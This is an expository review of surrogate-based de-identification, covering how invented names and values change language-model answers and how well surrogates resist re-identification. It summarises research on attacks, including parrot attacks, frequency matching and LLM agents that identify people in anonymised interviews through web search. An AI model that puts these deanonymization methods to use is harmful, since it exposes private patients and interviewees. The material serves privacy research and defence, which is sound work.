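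Whether replacing names or replacing values lowered scores more depended on the model. On 400 questions whose answers stayed the same, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and 0.6 when only the values did. Qwen3.5-35B lost 1.7 points when only the names changed and 4.5 when only the values did.

### Keys to world knowledge

A model can use the name of a company, drug, place or statute to recall facts that the text doesn't contain. It needs to know which company is laying off staff to judge whether the news is bad, and which bodies are the Earth and the Sun to explain an eclipse. If a program replaces one statute's name with another's, the model may apply the wrong time limit.

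Restoring the original name then hides the error, as in the example of Chicago's population. If a model accurately lists a surrogate drug's side effects, the restored answer attributes them to the drug the patient actually takes. With a label such as [DRUG-1], the model would have no side effects to list.

Two names for the same drug can be swapped without changing the correct answer. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is also sold as Coumadin, and whether a patient may take aspirin doesn't depend on which name is used. If a model's advice changes with the name, the model has made an error. A hospital could use such pairs to test how much a model's advice depends on the name, but not to hide which drug a patient takes.

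Changing place names also caused problems for older models. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) tested three language models trained to answer questions about a passage. New place names lowered their performance more than new names for people or organisations. The study traced the models' sensitivity to renaming partly to their reliance on knowledge about the original names. Models trained on examples labelled by people were fairly robust, whereas those trained on automatically labelled examples were not.

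Even country names can be swapped without changing the answer if outside knowledge doesn't help with the question. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on lists of 200 facts about historical countries, such as which country bordered which. The models had to check whether a fact was in the list, count a country's diplomatic relations or find the shortest chain of links between two countries. A second version used invented country names.

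Overall, scores with real and invented names differed by only 0.2%. Each list contained only some of the true facts, so knowing how many neighbours France has would not help a model count its neighbours in the list. Invented names may have helped on one task, finding the country with the most links, perhaps because familiar names led the models to guess.

Markowitz and colleagues asked short factual questions, which the models often got wrong with either set of names. Their result supports using surrogates for tasks that only require searching or counting within a document. It doesn't apply to questions like whether a patient's home town has a hospital.

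### Cues

A name can suggest a person's sex, ethnicity or generation. If "Martha" becomes "Martin", a model may interpret chest pain differently, which would be appropriate if the patient were a man. Replacing "Keller" with a surname associated with another ethnic group should usually leave the advice unchanged, and a model that changes it is biased.

Readers can't detect this kind of error from a single answer, because a slightly lower pain score or a more cautious prescription looks like an ordinary medical judgement. The difference shows only when someone compares many patients who are identical except for their names. A numbered label contains no false cue, so it is safer when the question doesn't depend on sex or background.

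The most thorough recent test of such cues in medicine found little effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, in a total of 24 configurations, short descriptions of patients in pain, including 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman from each of four ethnic groups. Some versions stated the group, and in others only the name suggested it, as with Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. The models rated the pain and decided whether to offer a strong painkiller.

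None of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, because the part of the study with four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models differed far more from one another, and the White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

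These were short cases with a fixed form of answer, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Older audits of names were less reassuring. Young and Matthews describe one that used 42 kinds of prompt, in which models gave systematically worse advice when a name was associated with an ethnic minority or with women. In another, with 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, models favoured names typical of White women. A more recent audit of hiring, lending and medical triage found no reliable difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons.

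The evidence therefore doesn't show that an unfamiliar surname will distort medical advice, but it doesn't rule this out for every model and task. Surrogate software can easily reduce the risk by choosing a name that matches the sex of the original and is similar in origin and generation.

### Relations

Some details matter because of their connection to others. Suppose Thomas Keller witnesses the will of Martha Keller, who leaves her house to her niece Anna Keller. English law normally cancels a gift to a witness's husband or wife, so the shared surname should prompt a lawyer to ask whether Thomas is married to Anna. If the software renames the three people Peter Kern, Helen Vogt and Julia Hofer, the lawyer loses that reason to ask, and nothing in the will shows that a clue is missing.

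A program that draws surnames at random may also give two strangers the same one, and a model may take them for relatives. Software that replaces first names and surnames separately, as Stanford's does, lets family members keep a shared surname.

Towns and their institutions are linked in the same way. If "Norden" becomes "Aurich" but "Norden District Hospital" stays, Keller seems to have passed over her local hospital for one in another town. A model might infer that she needed special treatment. The program would have to detect that the town's name is part of the hospital's name.

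Tighidet and colleagues handled such links by hand. They changed a place and the word for its inhabitants together, and recorded which people were related to each other. They also replaced descriptions that fit only one person with vaguer ones, because an invented name next to a phrase like "the greatest sprinter" contradicts what the model has learned.

Replacing only some of the details in a text can lower accuracy slightly more than replacing all of them. Seven models answered questions about documents in which researchers had replaced between 10% and 90% of the details. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half. For six of the models, it was lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were replaced, and less than a point higher when all of them were.

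Leaving half of the original details in place did not protect the models' accuracy, but the recovery is too small to show that a mixture is worse than full replacement. Partial replacement is normal in practice because detectors miss many details.

The same detail can affect the answer to one question but not another. For example, the random ages that Bao and colleagues tested spoiled the sorting of patients into age groups but not the sorting of their diagnoses.

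### Checks a user can run

A user who must not send the original text to an outside model cannot ask it the original question and compare the answers. But the user can compare several disguised versions with one another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create several sets of surrogates for the same text.
2. Ask the same question about each version and restore the originals in each answer.
3. Repeat the question several times with one of the sets, without changing anything.
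4. Compare how often the answers differ between sets with how often they differ between repeats.

The repeats matter because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical AI system's chosen action differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. For decisions about caution with controlled drugs, the share was 17.9%. If answers vary no more between surrogate sets than between repeats, the user has no evidence that the swaps affect the answers.

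Two or three sets of surrogates are not enough to reliably find an occasional problem. If one set in five leads to a wrong answer, the chance that five sets all miss the problem is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and with ten sets it is still about 11%. *What's in a Name?* (2020), an early test of name changes, replaced the names in each sentence 50 times and recorded the best and worst results. The worst result is worth checking for medical or legal advice, because a good average doesn't help the person who gets the bad answer.

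All the sets can lead to the same wrong answer. If every set replaces a real company with an unknown one, the model lacks the same background knowledge each time. If every set gives Keller an age between 65 and 69, the model will wrongly refuse her the vaccine each time. The sets should therefore include values on both sides of any limit that matters, and the user should look for the details that change the answer.

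It is usually better not to swap details that affect the answer. A hospital can keep a patient's exact age, which gives up some privacy, or check the age on its own computer and tell the model only that the patient is over 70. If the model needs several linked values, the software that replaces them should preserve their order, totals and approximate size.

Another useful check is to ask the same question with indexed placeholders. If the answer stays the same when [AGE-1] replaces 69, the model probably didn't need the age. If the model answers confidently with the surrogate but can't answer with the placeholder, its confidence depends on an invented value. The prompt should explicitly allow the reply "Cannot be determined", as Tighidet and colleagues' prompt did.

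Replacing a detail with a placeholder doesn't always reveal that the answer depends on it. In the infertility question from Deußer and colleagues, placeholders hid three of the four possible answers, and the model wrote that it could not verify its choice without knowing what they stood for. In their question about the euro, the model guessed which way the hidden exchange rate had moved. A refusal is therefore strong evidence that a detail matters, but an answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have guessed.

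A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers can apply the invariance test directly to past cases with known outcomes. It can ask the model about the original and the disguised text, then count how often the answers differ once the real details are restored. For names, Young and Matthews recommend trying several from each group, so that the effect of one unusual name isn't mistaken for bias, and testing every configuration in use. Results from the private model may not hold for the external one, because the models in these experiments reacted quite differently to the same swaps.

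## Do surrogates hide the identifiers that detection missed?

Surrogates hide some of the identifiers that detection missed. In the most careful test with human readers, the readers found about a quarter of the missed details. An attacker who trained a second detector to find them found about two-thirds. Surrogates therefore make a missed name less dangerous, but they can't make up for poor detection.

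### Twenty real names among a thousand

The idea of hiding in plain sight is that realistic surrogates make missed identifiers harder to pick out. Suppose a set of hospital notes mentions people by name 1,000 times, and a detector with 98% recall misses 20 of those mentions. If the software replaces the other 980 with [PERSON], every name left in the text is real, and a reader can list all 20. If it replaces them with surrogates, the notes still contain 1,000 names, and a reader who picks one at random has a 2% chance of picking a real one.

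Surrogates hide the missed identifiers only if the detector has found most of the identifiers. The commercial tool that Bao and colleagues tested left nearly half of the sensitive details in the Spanish case reports unchanged, so someone who picked a detail at random would find a real one almost half the time.

### Three tests against attackers

*Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) describes a pilot study of 31 oncology notes and 50 family practice notes. Two people who extract data from medical records professionally and one health informatics specialist read the altered notes. The surrogates concealed about 90% of the details that the detector had missed.

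If r is the detector's recall and h is the share of missed details that stay hidden, the share of all details that are either replaced or hidden is

r + (1 − r)h.

If surrogates hide 90% of missed identifiers (h = 0.9), a detector with 94% recall protects 99.4% of all identifiers. On this basis, Carrell and colleagues projected that existing detectors could protect more than 99% without being improved, though they called for larger and more rigorous tests.

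In 2019 several of the same researchers tested a stronger attacker. A health system in Washington State acted as the defender and simulated the release of 800 real outpatient notes with surrogates. The attacker had only these notes and didn't know which names were real. The attacker labelled everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a new detector on them and applied it to the other half. The attacker then suspected that any identifier the new detector missed was real, assuming that the defender's detector had missed it too. The researchers called this a parrot attack because the attacker imitates the defender.

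The attacker correctly identified 211 of the 310 missed details (68%) but also flagged 191 surrogates as real, so just over half of the 402 flagged details were correct. The attacker couldn't tell which ones were real without checking another source, but checking 402 details is far easier than checking 800 whole notes.

The third test, in 2020, again used human readers, but this time their task was to find the real details that detection had missed. Four people, two from inside the institution that had written the notes and two from outside, searched 100 notes from each of two health systems. On average they found 26.8% of the missed details, and 37.2% of the details they flagged as real were real. The insiders found 32% and the outsiders 22%. The table shows the averages by type of detail.

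| Type of detail | Share of missed details found | Share of accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient names | 23% | 57% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Organisations | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Ages | 9% | 37% |

Ages were the best hidden, probably because a real age looks much like an invented one. Organisations were the worst hidden. A reader may recognise the name of a real local clinic but not an invented one.

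The formula gives a rough comparison of the three tests, assuming each attacker would find the same share of missed details whatever the detector's recall.

| Attacker | Missed details found | Protected at 94% recall | Protected at 98% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers, 2013 | about 10% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Second detector, 2019 | 68% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Four hostile readers, 2020 | 27% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

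Surrogates added about two points of protection against the second detector at 94% recall and less than one point at 98%. All three tests predate current language models, which could search for odd names with little effort.

### Why missed details look different

The parrot attack works because the details that one detector misses tend to be hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues ran 11 detectors on the original text and compared the details that the commercial tool had replaced with those it had left alone. The detectors found 83.5% of the dates that the tool had replaced but only 43.0% of those it had left alone. For names the gap was smaller, 79.1% against 72.3%. Some of the details left alone were outside the tool's scope, but an attacker can still exploit the fact that many surviving originals are harder to detect than the details replaced by surrogates.

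Poor surrogates make missed originals easier to spot. The three detectors that Bao and colleagues used for this comparison found Faker's values slightly more often than the real values they replaced. Presidio, for example, found 78.9% of Faker's values and 75.9% of the real ones. Real records contain more odd spellings and unusual names than Faker produces, so a missed original looks irregular beside its neighbours. The commercial tool masked about three-quarters of e-mail addresses by replacing most of the characters with x's, so a real address that it missed would be obvious among them.

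Surrogates also hide missed names less well when an attacker can get the list they came from. Anyone can download Faker's lists of names, and an attacker who knows which one the software used can ignore every name on it. A rare surname that isn't on the list must be real. Posada and colleagues' list is short, so if it leaked, an attacker could identify many real surnames this way. A larger, private list that includes rare names would hide missed names better.

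### One odd name among the surrogates

A consistent mapping, which most surrogate software uses, makes a missed name easier to spot. Suppose Martha Keller's surname occurs ten times in a note and the detector finds it 95% of the time. If each mention is an independent chance, the probability that the detector misses at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The note then has "Vogt" nine times and "Keller" once. If the sentence containing "Keller" is "Dr. Kern sent Keller home", and the patient admitted was called Vogt, a reader can work out that Keller is the patient's real name.

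A single missed name probably exposes the patient less among surrogates than among placeholders. A reader may take a stray "Keller" for a relative or a nurse, and hostile readers in a 2020 study found fewer than a quarter of the missed patient names. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that the exposure is the same in both cases. A consistent mapping does give an attacker a simple clue, because the real names are the rare ones.

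### Changing the surrogate on purpose

Osborne and colleagues remove the clue by giving the same person several surrogates within one document. At each mention, their program either repeats the previous surrogate or draws a new one, with equal probability. This process is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the one before. The table shows their example, in which the detector found six mentions of a patient called Sandy.

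| Mention | Consistent | Random | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sara | Kim | Sara |
| 2 | Sara | Nisha | Sara |
| 3 | Sara | Cathy | Ann |
| 4 | Sara | Maria | Maria |
| 5 | Sara | Hannah | Maria |
| 6 | Sara | Lin | Maria |

If the detector misses one further mention, "Sandy" stands out in the consistent version, but in the random version it is one of seven names that each occur once. If the detector misses two mentions, "Sandy" is the only name that occurs twice in the random version, whereas in the Markov version it is still less common than "Maria". Repeated surrogates on either side of the real name could also give it away, because "Maria, Sandy, Maria" looks like an interrupted run. According to *BRATsynthetic*, the 2022 preprint by Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues that introduced the program, the software scatters repeated surrogates through the document for this reason.

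To measure the benefit, Osborne and colleagues simulated detection errors 1,000 times on 3,617 notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. They looked only at details such as names and record numbers, any one of which could identify a patient. They counted any miss as a leak with a consistent mapping, but with the other two methods they counted a leak only if there were more misses than the highest number of times the program had repeated a surrogate.

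With 99.9% recall, the share of notes with a leak fell from 27.1% under a consistent mapping to 0.1% under the Markov chain. With 95% recall it fell from 94.2% to 57.7%. (The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the second miss rate as 0.5%, but the preprint gives 5%, which fits the rest of the results.)

A rough calculation shows why the method works better at high recall. The median Alabama note contains 224 of these details, partly because a footer repeats the patient's name and record number on every page. If all 224 were mentions of one name, the longest run of a single surrogate would be about eight. The detector misses about two mentions at 99% recall, which a run of eight can hide, but about 11 at 95% recall, which is too many. Doubling the length of a note doubles the number of misses but adds only about one to the longest run, so the method protects long notes poorly unless recall is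 very high.

Simancek and Vydiswaran (2024), in *Handling Name Errors of a BERT-Based Text De-Identification System*, used a real detector, which found 88% of the words in names. They trained it on most of a set of 400 hospital discharge summaries and tested it on 80, repeating this with five different splits. They let the Markov chain use each surrogate at most four times, because names in the original notes most often appeared four times. They counted a leak when the patient's real name was the most frequent name in the altered note, which happened in 13.1% of notes with random surrogates and 3.8% with the Markov chain. They did not test a consistent mapping. Even with the Markov chain, a name that the detector misses more than four times is still exposed.

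Both studies assume an attacker who only counts names. In Osborne and colleagues' example, a note with one missed mention passes as safe, although the only possible names for the patient are Sara, Ann, Maria and Sandy. An attacker who guesses has a one-in-four chance of being right, and one who also has a list of the hospital's patients may not need to guess. Changing the surrogates does not disguise a name that is hard to detect, so it would probably give little protection against a parrot attack. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither this attack nor one by a language model.

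### What the changing names cost

The method deliberately creates an error called fragmentation. In Martha Keller's discharge letter, it might change her name to Helen Vogt where Dr. Weiss admits her and to Ruth Ahrens where Dr. Kern discharges her. A reader could no longer tell that the two names refer to the same patient.

Osborne and colleagues found that surrogates did little damage on tasks that extract facts from notes. One task was to decide whether a condition belongs to the patient or to someone else, which changed names might make harder. A BERT model trained for the task had an F1 score of 0.914 on the original notes, 0.918 with consistent surrogates and 0.927 with the Markov chain. These differences could easily be due to chance. An older program that looks for genetic markers gave different results on five of 144 documents. In some of them, a surrogate had changed the words near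 "ER" (emergency room), and the program read it as estrogen receptor, a breast cancer marker. This also happened with consistent surrogates.

The clues for these tasks usually lie within a sentence or two, so the model doesn't need to know that a person on page one is the same as a person on page four. When Deußer and colleagues gave different people the same label, a model's score on reasoning puzzles fell sharply. Giving one person several names also breaks the links that such puzzles depend on, though nobody in these studies measured the effect. The Markov chain is therefore a reasonable choice for notes that researchers will search for drugs or diagnoses, but a poor one for a prompt that asks a model to reason about one patient, since the model may treat Helen Vogt and Ruth Ahrens as two people.

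### Matching names by how often they occur

Another worry is that a consistent mapping preserves how often each name appears. If "Smith" is the most common surname in a country and "Vogt" is the most common surrogate in a set of documents, an attacker might guess that Vogt stands for Smith.

Maier and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify people by matching name frequencies in their collections of cardiology letters, judgments, news and e-mails, where each name kept the same surrogate throughout a collection. One simulated attacker had a public list of name frequencies, and another had the true frequencies in the collection itself, which no real attacker would know. The first recovered no identities in any of the four collections, and the second recovered at most one in each. When the attacker could decline to answer doubtful cases, even a low confidence threshold left only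 11 answers out of 25,677 for the cardiology letters, none of them correct, and no answers for the other collections.

Public lists are probably a poor guide because a name's frequency in a set of documents depends mostly on who appears there. A busy manager's rare surname, for example, can be the most common name in a company's e-mail. The result covers only one kind of attack, and the names in the cardiology letters were artificial. Still, the attacker did learn some real names because the detector had missed them and they remained in the text.

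Maier and colleagues found that frequency matching failed at every level of recall they tried, so a hospital that improves its detector doesn't seem to make this attack easier. They had expected better detection to make it easier to match frequencies, since more names would have stable surrogates, but harder to link people through the surrounding text.

### Better detection or cleverer replacement?

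Maier and colleagues conclude that a hospital or company that wants to limit leaks should run many detectors and replace whatever any of them marks. On the Enron e-mails, a combination of 13 detectors had a recall of 99.06% for people and left 152 names in clear text. Requiring two detectors to agree before replacing a word lowered recall to 83.10% and left 1,816 names in clear text. It also made linking people through the surrounding text about five times as successful.

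Osborne and colleagues argue instead that a better replacement method can protect patients more than a four-point gain in recall. The two teams disagree largely because they count different things. Maier and colleagues count names, and raising recall from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the missed ones. Osborne and colleagues count notes with at least one leak, and a long note can have many misses. If the mapping is consistent and misses are independent, the gain reduces the chance of at least one miss as follows.

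| Identifying details in the note | At 95% recall | At 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (median for MIMIC discharge notes) | 23% | 5% |
| 224 (median for the Alabama notes) | nearly 100% | 89% |

Better recall is clearly worth the money for short notes. For the long Alabama notes, it hardly changes the share of notes with a miss, but the Markov chain isn't the only remedy. A simple rule can remove the footers, as Osborne and colleagues point out. Software can also replace every occurrence of a name with the same surrogate once the detector has found it anywhere in the document. If the detector finds only one of ten mentions of "Keller", this replaces the other nine and still gives the patient a single name. Misspellings and nicknames would still escape, and the software would wrongly replace common words that are also names, as happened when Niklaus and colleagues applied such a rule to Swiss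 court rulings.

Advice to improve recall is useful only if a hospital can measure recall correctly. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) compared detectors on 100 children's cancer notes from a Texas hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best F1, had 96.0% recall. An earlier version of Stanford's program had 75.9%, though it ran without the list of patients' real details that it normally uses. Many of the model's misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Naming four kinds of local identifier in the prompt recovered 48 of 61 such misses.

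The human annotators had missed local terms too. When Palacios and colleagues corrected the annotations in the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, the model's measured recall with the original prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst cases, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. But surrogates are also worst at hiding local abbreviations from insiders, who know immediately that "TCH" is real.

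Replacing everything that any detector marks alters much of the text, because the 13 detectors also marked more than a third of the ordinary words in the e-mails. Naming local identifiers in a prompt caused less over-marking. Precision fell from 88% to 81%, and a further instruction not to mark clinical text raised it to 83%. A hospital can try prompt changes like these to improve recall before it accepts either heavily altered text or text that gives one patient several names.

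Stanford's research repository, which holds records of more than 3.4 million patients, uses surrogates as a backup to detection. Callahan, Ashley and colleagues write in *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023) that if the detector misses a real name, the surrogates ensure that nobody can tell which names are original. The 2019 and 2020 tests don't support a claim that strong. Stanford's own rules are more cautious. The university classes even de-identified patient data as high risk, keeps it on a secure platform, and makes researchers sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

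## Can people still be identified by someone with outside knowledge?

People can often still be identified. Even if software replaces every name, the rest of the text may fit only one person, and an attacker who knows something about that person, or can look it up, may recognise them. Language models have made looking people up easy. In the test that comes closest to surrogate text, 12 model configurations, 11 of which could search the web, identified an average of 75% of the people in a set of interviews. After researchers replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the average fell to 34%.

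### What remains when every name is gone

Suppose a stranger reads Martha Keller's discharge letter after software has replaced all the names but left her age (71), her town and her former job as a ferry captain. If the town has 25,000 people, half of them women, and one person in 80 is 71, about 156 women there are 71. If one in 1,000 of those women was once a ferry captain, the expected number of matches is 0.16, so a second match is unlikely.

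Surrogates for the town and age disrupt this search, because the letter now describes a 69-year-old woman from Aurich. But a neighbour who recognises the retired ferry captain will still know who she is.

Events can identify people too. Shifted dates keep the same intervals between them, so someone who knows that Keller went to hospital twice, nine days apart, can look for a record with that gap. Writing style is a clue to the author of a text, such as the doctor who wrote the letter.

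How well an attack works depends on what the attacker already knows or can look up. Some attackers have only the text, and others also have a shortlist, such as the names of everyone on a ward. The best-equipped attackers can search the web or compare the text with a second collection of documents. Surrogates that protect people from an attacker with only the text may fail against one who can search the web.

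### An attacker who sees only the text

Jathanna tested SurrogateShield against an attacker who had only the disguised messages. He gave 100 of them, containing 196 personal details, to Claude Haiku, a small commercial model. He told it that a program had replaced certain types of detail and asked it to recover the originals. It recovered none from the messages with surrogates and three (1.53%), a name and two places, from the same messages with typed placeholders.

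Three recoveries are too few to show that surrogates are safer. If both methods were equally safe, all three would occur with the same method about one time in four. Surrogates had no recoveries in 196 attempts, but their true recovery rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Jathanna argues that a larger model would be no better at recovering the original, because a randomly chosen surrogate has no statistical connection to it. This is true of the replaced word, but the words around it can still identify a person. He acknowledges that someone who writes that they are the only radiologist at a particular hospital reveals who they are without giving a name.

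His experiment could not have measured that risk. A language model had written the messages about invented people, so no outside information about them existed. The experiment also counted only exact recoveries of the original values. Its results therefore apply to a company that stores the messages and tries to guess the hidden words, but not to one that tries to identify the person.

### An attacker with a shortlist

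Maier and colleagues gave the attacker more information. They marked one mention of a person in a document and gave the language model gpt-oss-120B ten candidate names to choose from. Guessing would score 0.100, and the model scored 0.995 on the original court judgments. The table shows its scores on the disguised documents.

| Documents | Surrogates | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 0.110 | 0.340 |
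| News and other genres | 0.290 | 0.630 |
| Cardiology letters | 0.085 | 0.120 |

Maier and colleagues don't conclude that surrogates protect people much better than placeholders, although the results for the first two collections appear to show this. Both versions replace the same words, and changing every surrogate back to [PERSON] reproduced the placeholder version character for character in all 1,268 judgments. An attacker who knows how the software works can do the same and raise the score from 0.110 to 0.340. Simply telling the model about the method raised it to 0.165.

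They suggest that the model memorized some of the documents during training. With a placeholder, it can retrieve the name of the person the judgment was about. A surrogate gives it a conflicting name, which suppresses the memorized one without removing any of the clues. The scores fit this explanation. They are highest for news texts, which exist in many copies, lower for the public judgments, and close to chance for the cardiology letters, which are not freely available and contain artificial names.

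A hospital with unpublished notes should therefore not expect surrogates to protect patients better than placeholders do against an attacker with a shortlist of names. The cardiology scores are low with both methods, but the model in this test had only names and, in some runs, other text from the same disguised collection. A real attacker with a list of ward patients might also know their ages, jobs or dates of admission.

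### An attacker with a second collection of documents

An attacker who has a second set of documents can compare the text around mentions of people in both sets. Maier and colleagues simulated this with the Enron e-mails. Their attacker already knew whom some of the messages mentioned, built a profile of the words that usually appeared around each of 3,697 people, and tried to match the people in other messages to these profiles.

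On the original e-mails, the attacker's first choice was right for 71.98% of the mentions. After the software replaced the names and other identifiers that 13 detectors had found, the first choice was right for 0.93%. An attacker who first trained a program on labelled examples reached 3.94%. Random guessing would be right only once in 3,697 attempts, so the trained attacker still did about 146 times better than chance.

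The sharp drop suggests that much of the useful context was other names, which the surrogates also removed. In the cardiology letters, the untrained attack identified nobody. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack succeeded only 2.73% of the time even on the original letters. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so the attack had no other letter to compare it with, and discharge letters use similar wording for all patients.

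Maier and colleagues compared words, but language models can compare the facts that a text states or implies about someone. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked them to accounts on the discussion site Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. Language models then summarised the profiles and judged which account belonged to which person.

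With 1,000 candidate accounts, the attack found 68.3% of the right matches when set so that 90% of its answers were correct. With 89,000 candidates, it still found 55.2%. An older technique that compares fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1% at the same precision.

More details make matching easier. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched people by the films they discussed in different parts of Reddit, a large discussion site. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient's complete file should therefore be easier to match than a single letter.

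The attacker often doesn't know whether the person is in the second collection at all. Lermen and colleagues calculate precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, as

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N).

Here π is the share of people who appear in the second collection. Of those people, the attacker matches a share T correctly and a share F to the wrong person. Of the people who don't appear, the attacker still gives a name for a share N.

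Suppose an attacker correctly matches 60% of the people who are in a collection, gives a wrong match for another 5% of them, and gives a match for 2% of the people who aren't in it. If everyone the attacker looks for is in the collection, about 92% of the matches are right. If only one person in 100 is, about 23% are right, because most of the matches are for people who aren't there. An attacker can reduce these errors by answering only when very confident. On Reddit profiles, one attack still found about 9% of the possible matches, with 90% of its answers correct, when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

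These experiments show that an attacker can identify people without their names. They provide less evidence about surrogates, because the researchers removed identifiers without inserting false ones. The people in the tests had also written at length about themselves, and those in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their accounts. A doctor's two-page description of a patient contains fewer clues, though some, such as a rare diagnosis, may be more distinctive.

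### Searching the web: from 2023 to 2026

The earliest large test of language models on court decisions was reassuring. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether models could identify people in 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which agreed to check a limited number of the results. Two small models trained on legal text each identified one person, the same one in both cases. GPT-4, tested on the 50 most promising rulings, answered that the person's name was not in the text.

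The models did better when people prepared the evidence. Nyffenegger and colleagues linked seven rulings to news reports by hand and collected about 100 articles for each. They added 1,000 unrelated articles, and a program picked out the passages most similar to each ruling. Given those passages, GPT-4 could identify defendants. The researchers nonetheless concluded that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings at the time.

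Language models can now search for the outside knowledge needed to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent, a model that plans and runs its own web searches, descriptions of 338 Hacker News users with names and account details left out. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify people from real interviews. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted conversations with 125 scientists about how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li had already taken the 24 that mentioned a publication and matched six to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who discussed their past research. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those matches correct.

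The result is often reported as at least nine of 125 participants identified, or about 7%. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the identifications against a list of names, so the figure depends on the researchers' judgement. They rejected two matches because the interviews contradicted the scientists' academic profiles. The agent refused or gave no name for the other 22 scientists.

### A test with known identities

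In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) simulated interviews with real people whose identities they knew, so they could check attackers' guesses. They started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work. For each person, a language model used public web pages to write an interview about using AI at work. The researchers removed all personal names and other direct identifiers, and hid the forum from the attackers' search results. Readers asked to tell the simulated interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

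The five best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, have weights that anyone can download, so an attacker could run them without going through a company that might block the request. Even without web search, three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

The attacking models' high-confidence answers were usually correct, at rates of 89% to 97% for six of the models with web search. Finding the right page was the hard part. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the model identified them in 91% of cases.

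The results do not apply to the general public, because everyone in the test had a public profile. Wen and Li also tried to identify people in all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, which included workers and artists as well as scientists. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. They used a smaller model for this attempt, so stronger models might find more.

Attackers have improved quickly since the Swiss study. On 143 of the simulated interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Part of the gap is probably due to the difference in model size. Wen and Li tested interviews, so their results don't show how many defendants a current agent could identify in the Swiss rulings. The rulings are harder in one respect, because a defendant may appear only in a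 few local news reports.

### False details against a searching attacker

The best evidence on surrogates comes from the same 143 interviews. Wen and Li chose them from interviews that at least one model had solved, which is why the starting success rate is so high. They altered the text in five ways and repeated the attack with 12 model configurations.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | People identified, average of 12 configurations |
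|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names of places, organisations and other entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages and paraphrases them | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages and redacts them | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Plausible false values replace identifying facts | 0.85% | 34.2% |

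Masking entities, as most de-identification software does, helped little. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The clues were in ordinary phrases that name detectors do not mark, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time.

The method in the last row of the table is the closest to surrogate replacement. A language model received a list of true facts about each person, found the ones that appeared in the interview and replaced each with a false value of the same type. This more than halved the attackers' average success. It worked about as well as redacting identifying passages, but changed a third as much text.

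Even with false values in place of the real details, at least one of the 12 attacker configurations identified the person in 99 of 143 interviews (69%). Kimi K3 identified 57% of the people.

Wen and Li found two reasons. In some interviews, the software had changed a fact in one passage but left a related clue elsewhere. In others, the attacker noticed that a detail didn't fit, took it for a transcription error and kept the candidate who matched the other details. So a conflicting detail may suppress a model's memory, as in the shortlist test on court judgments, but a model that reasons about the evidence can disregard it.

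A hospital would probably get less protection from the same method, because the software in this test was given a list of the facts to look for. An ordinary detector has no record that a patient once gave a newspaper interview about the ferry. But most patients have a smaller public profile than the people in the test.

Better protection would require changing every related fact together, so that the text describes a consistent but fictitious person. This would also remove more of the information the reader needs. For example, changing a patient's occupation may conceal their identity, but it can also remove the sign of asbestos exposure that explains their cough. Wen and Li did not measure how useful the altered interviews remained.

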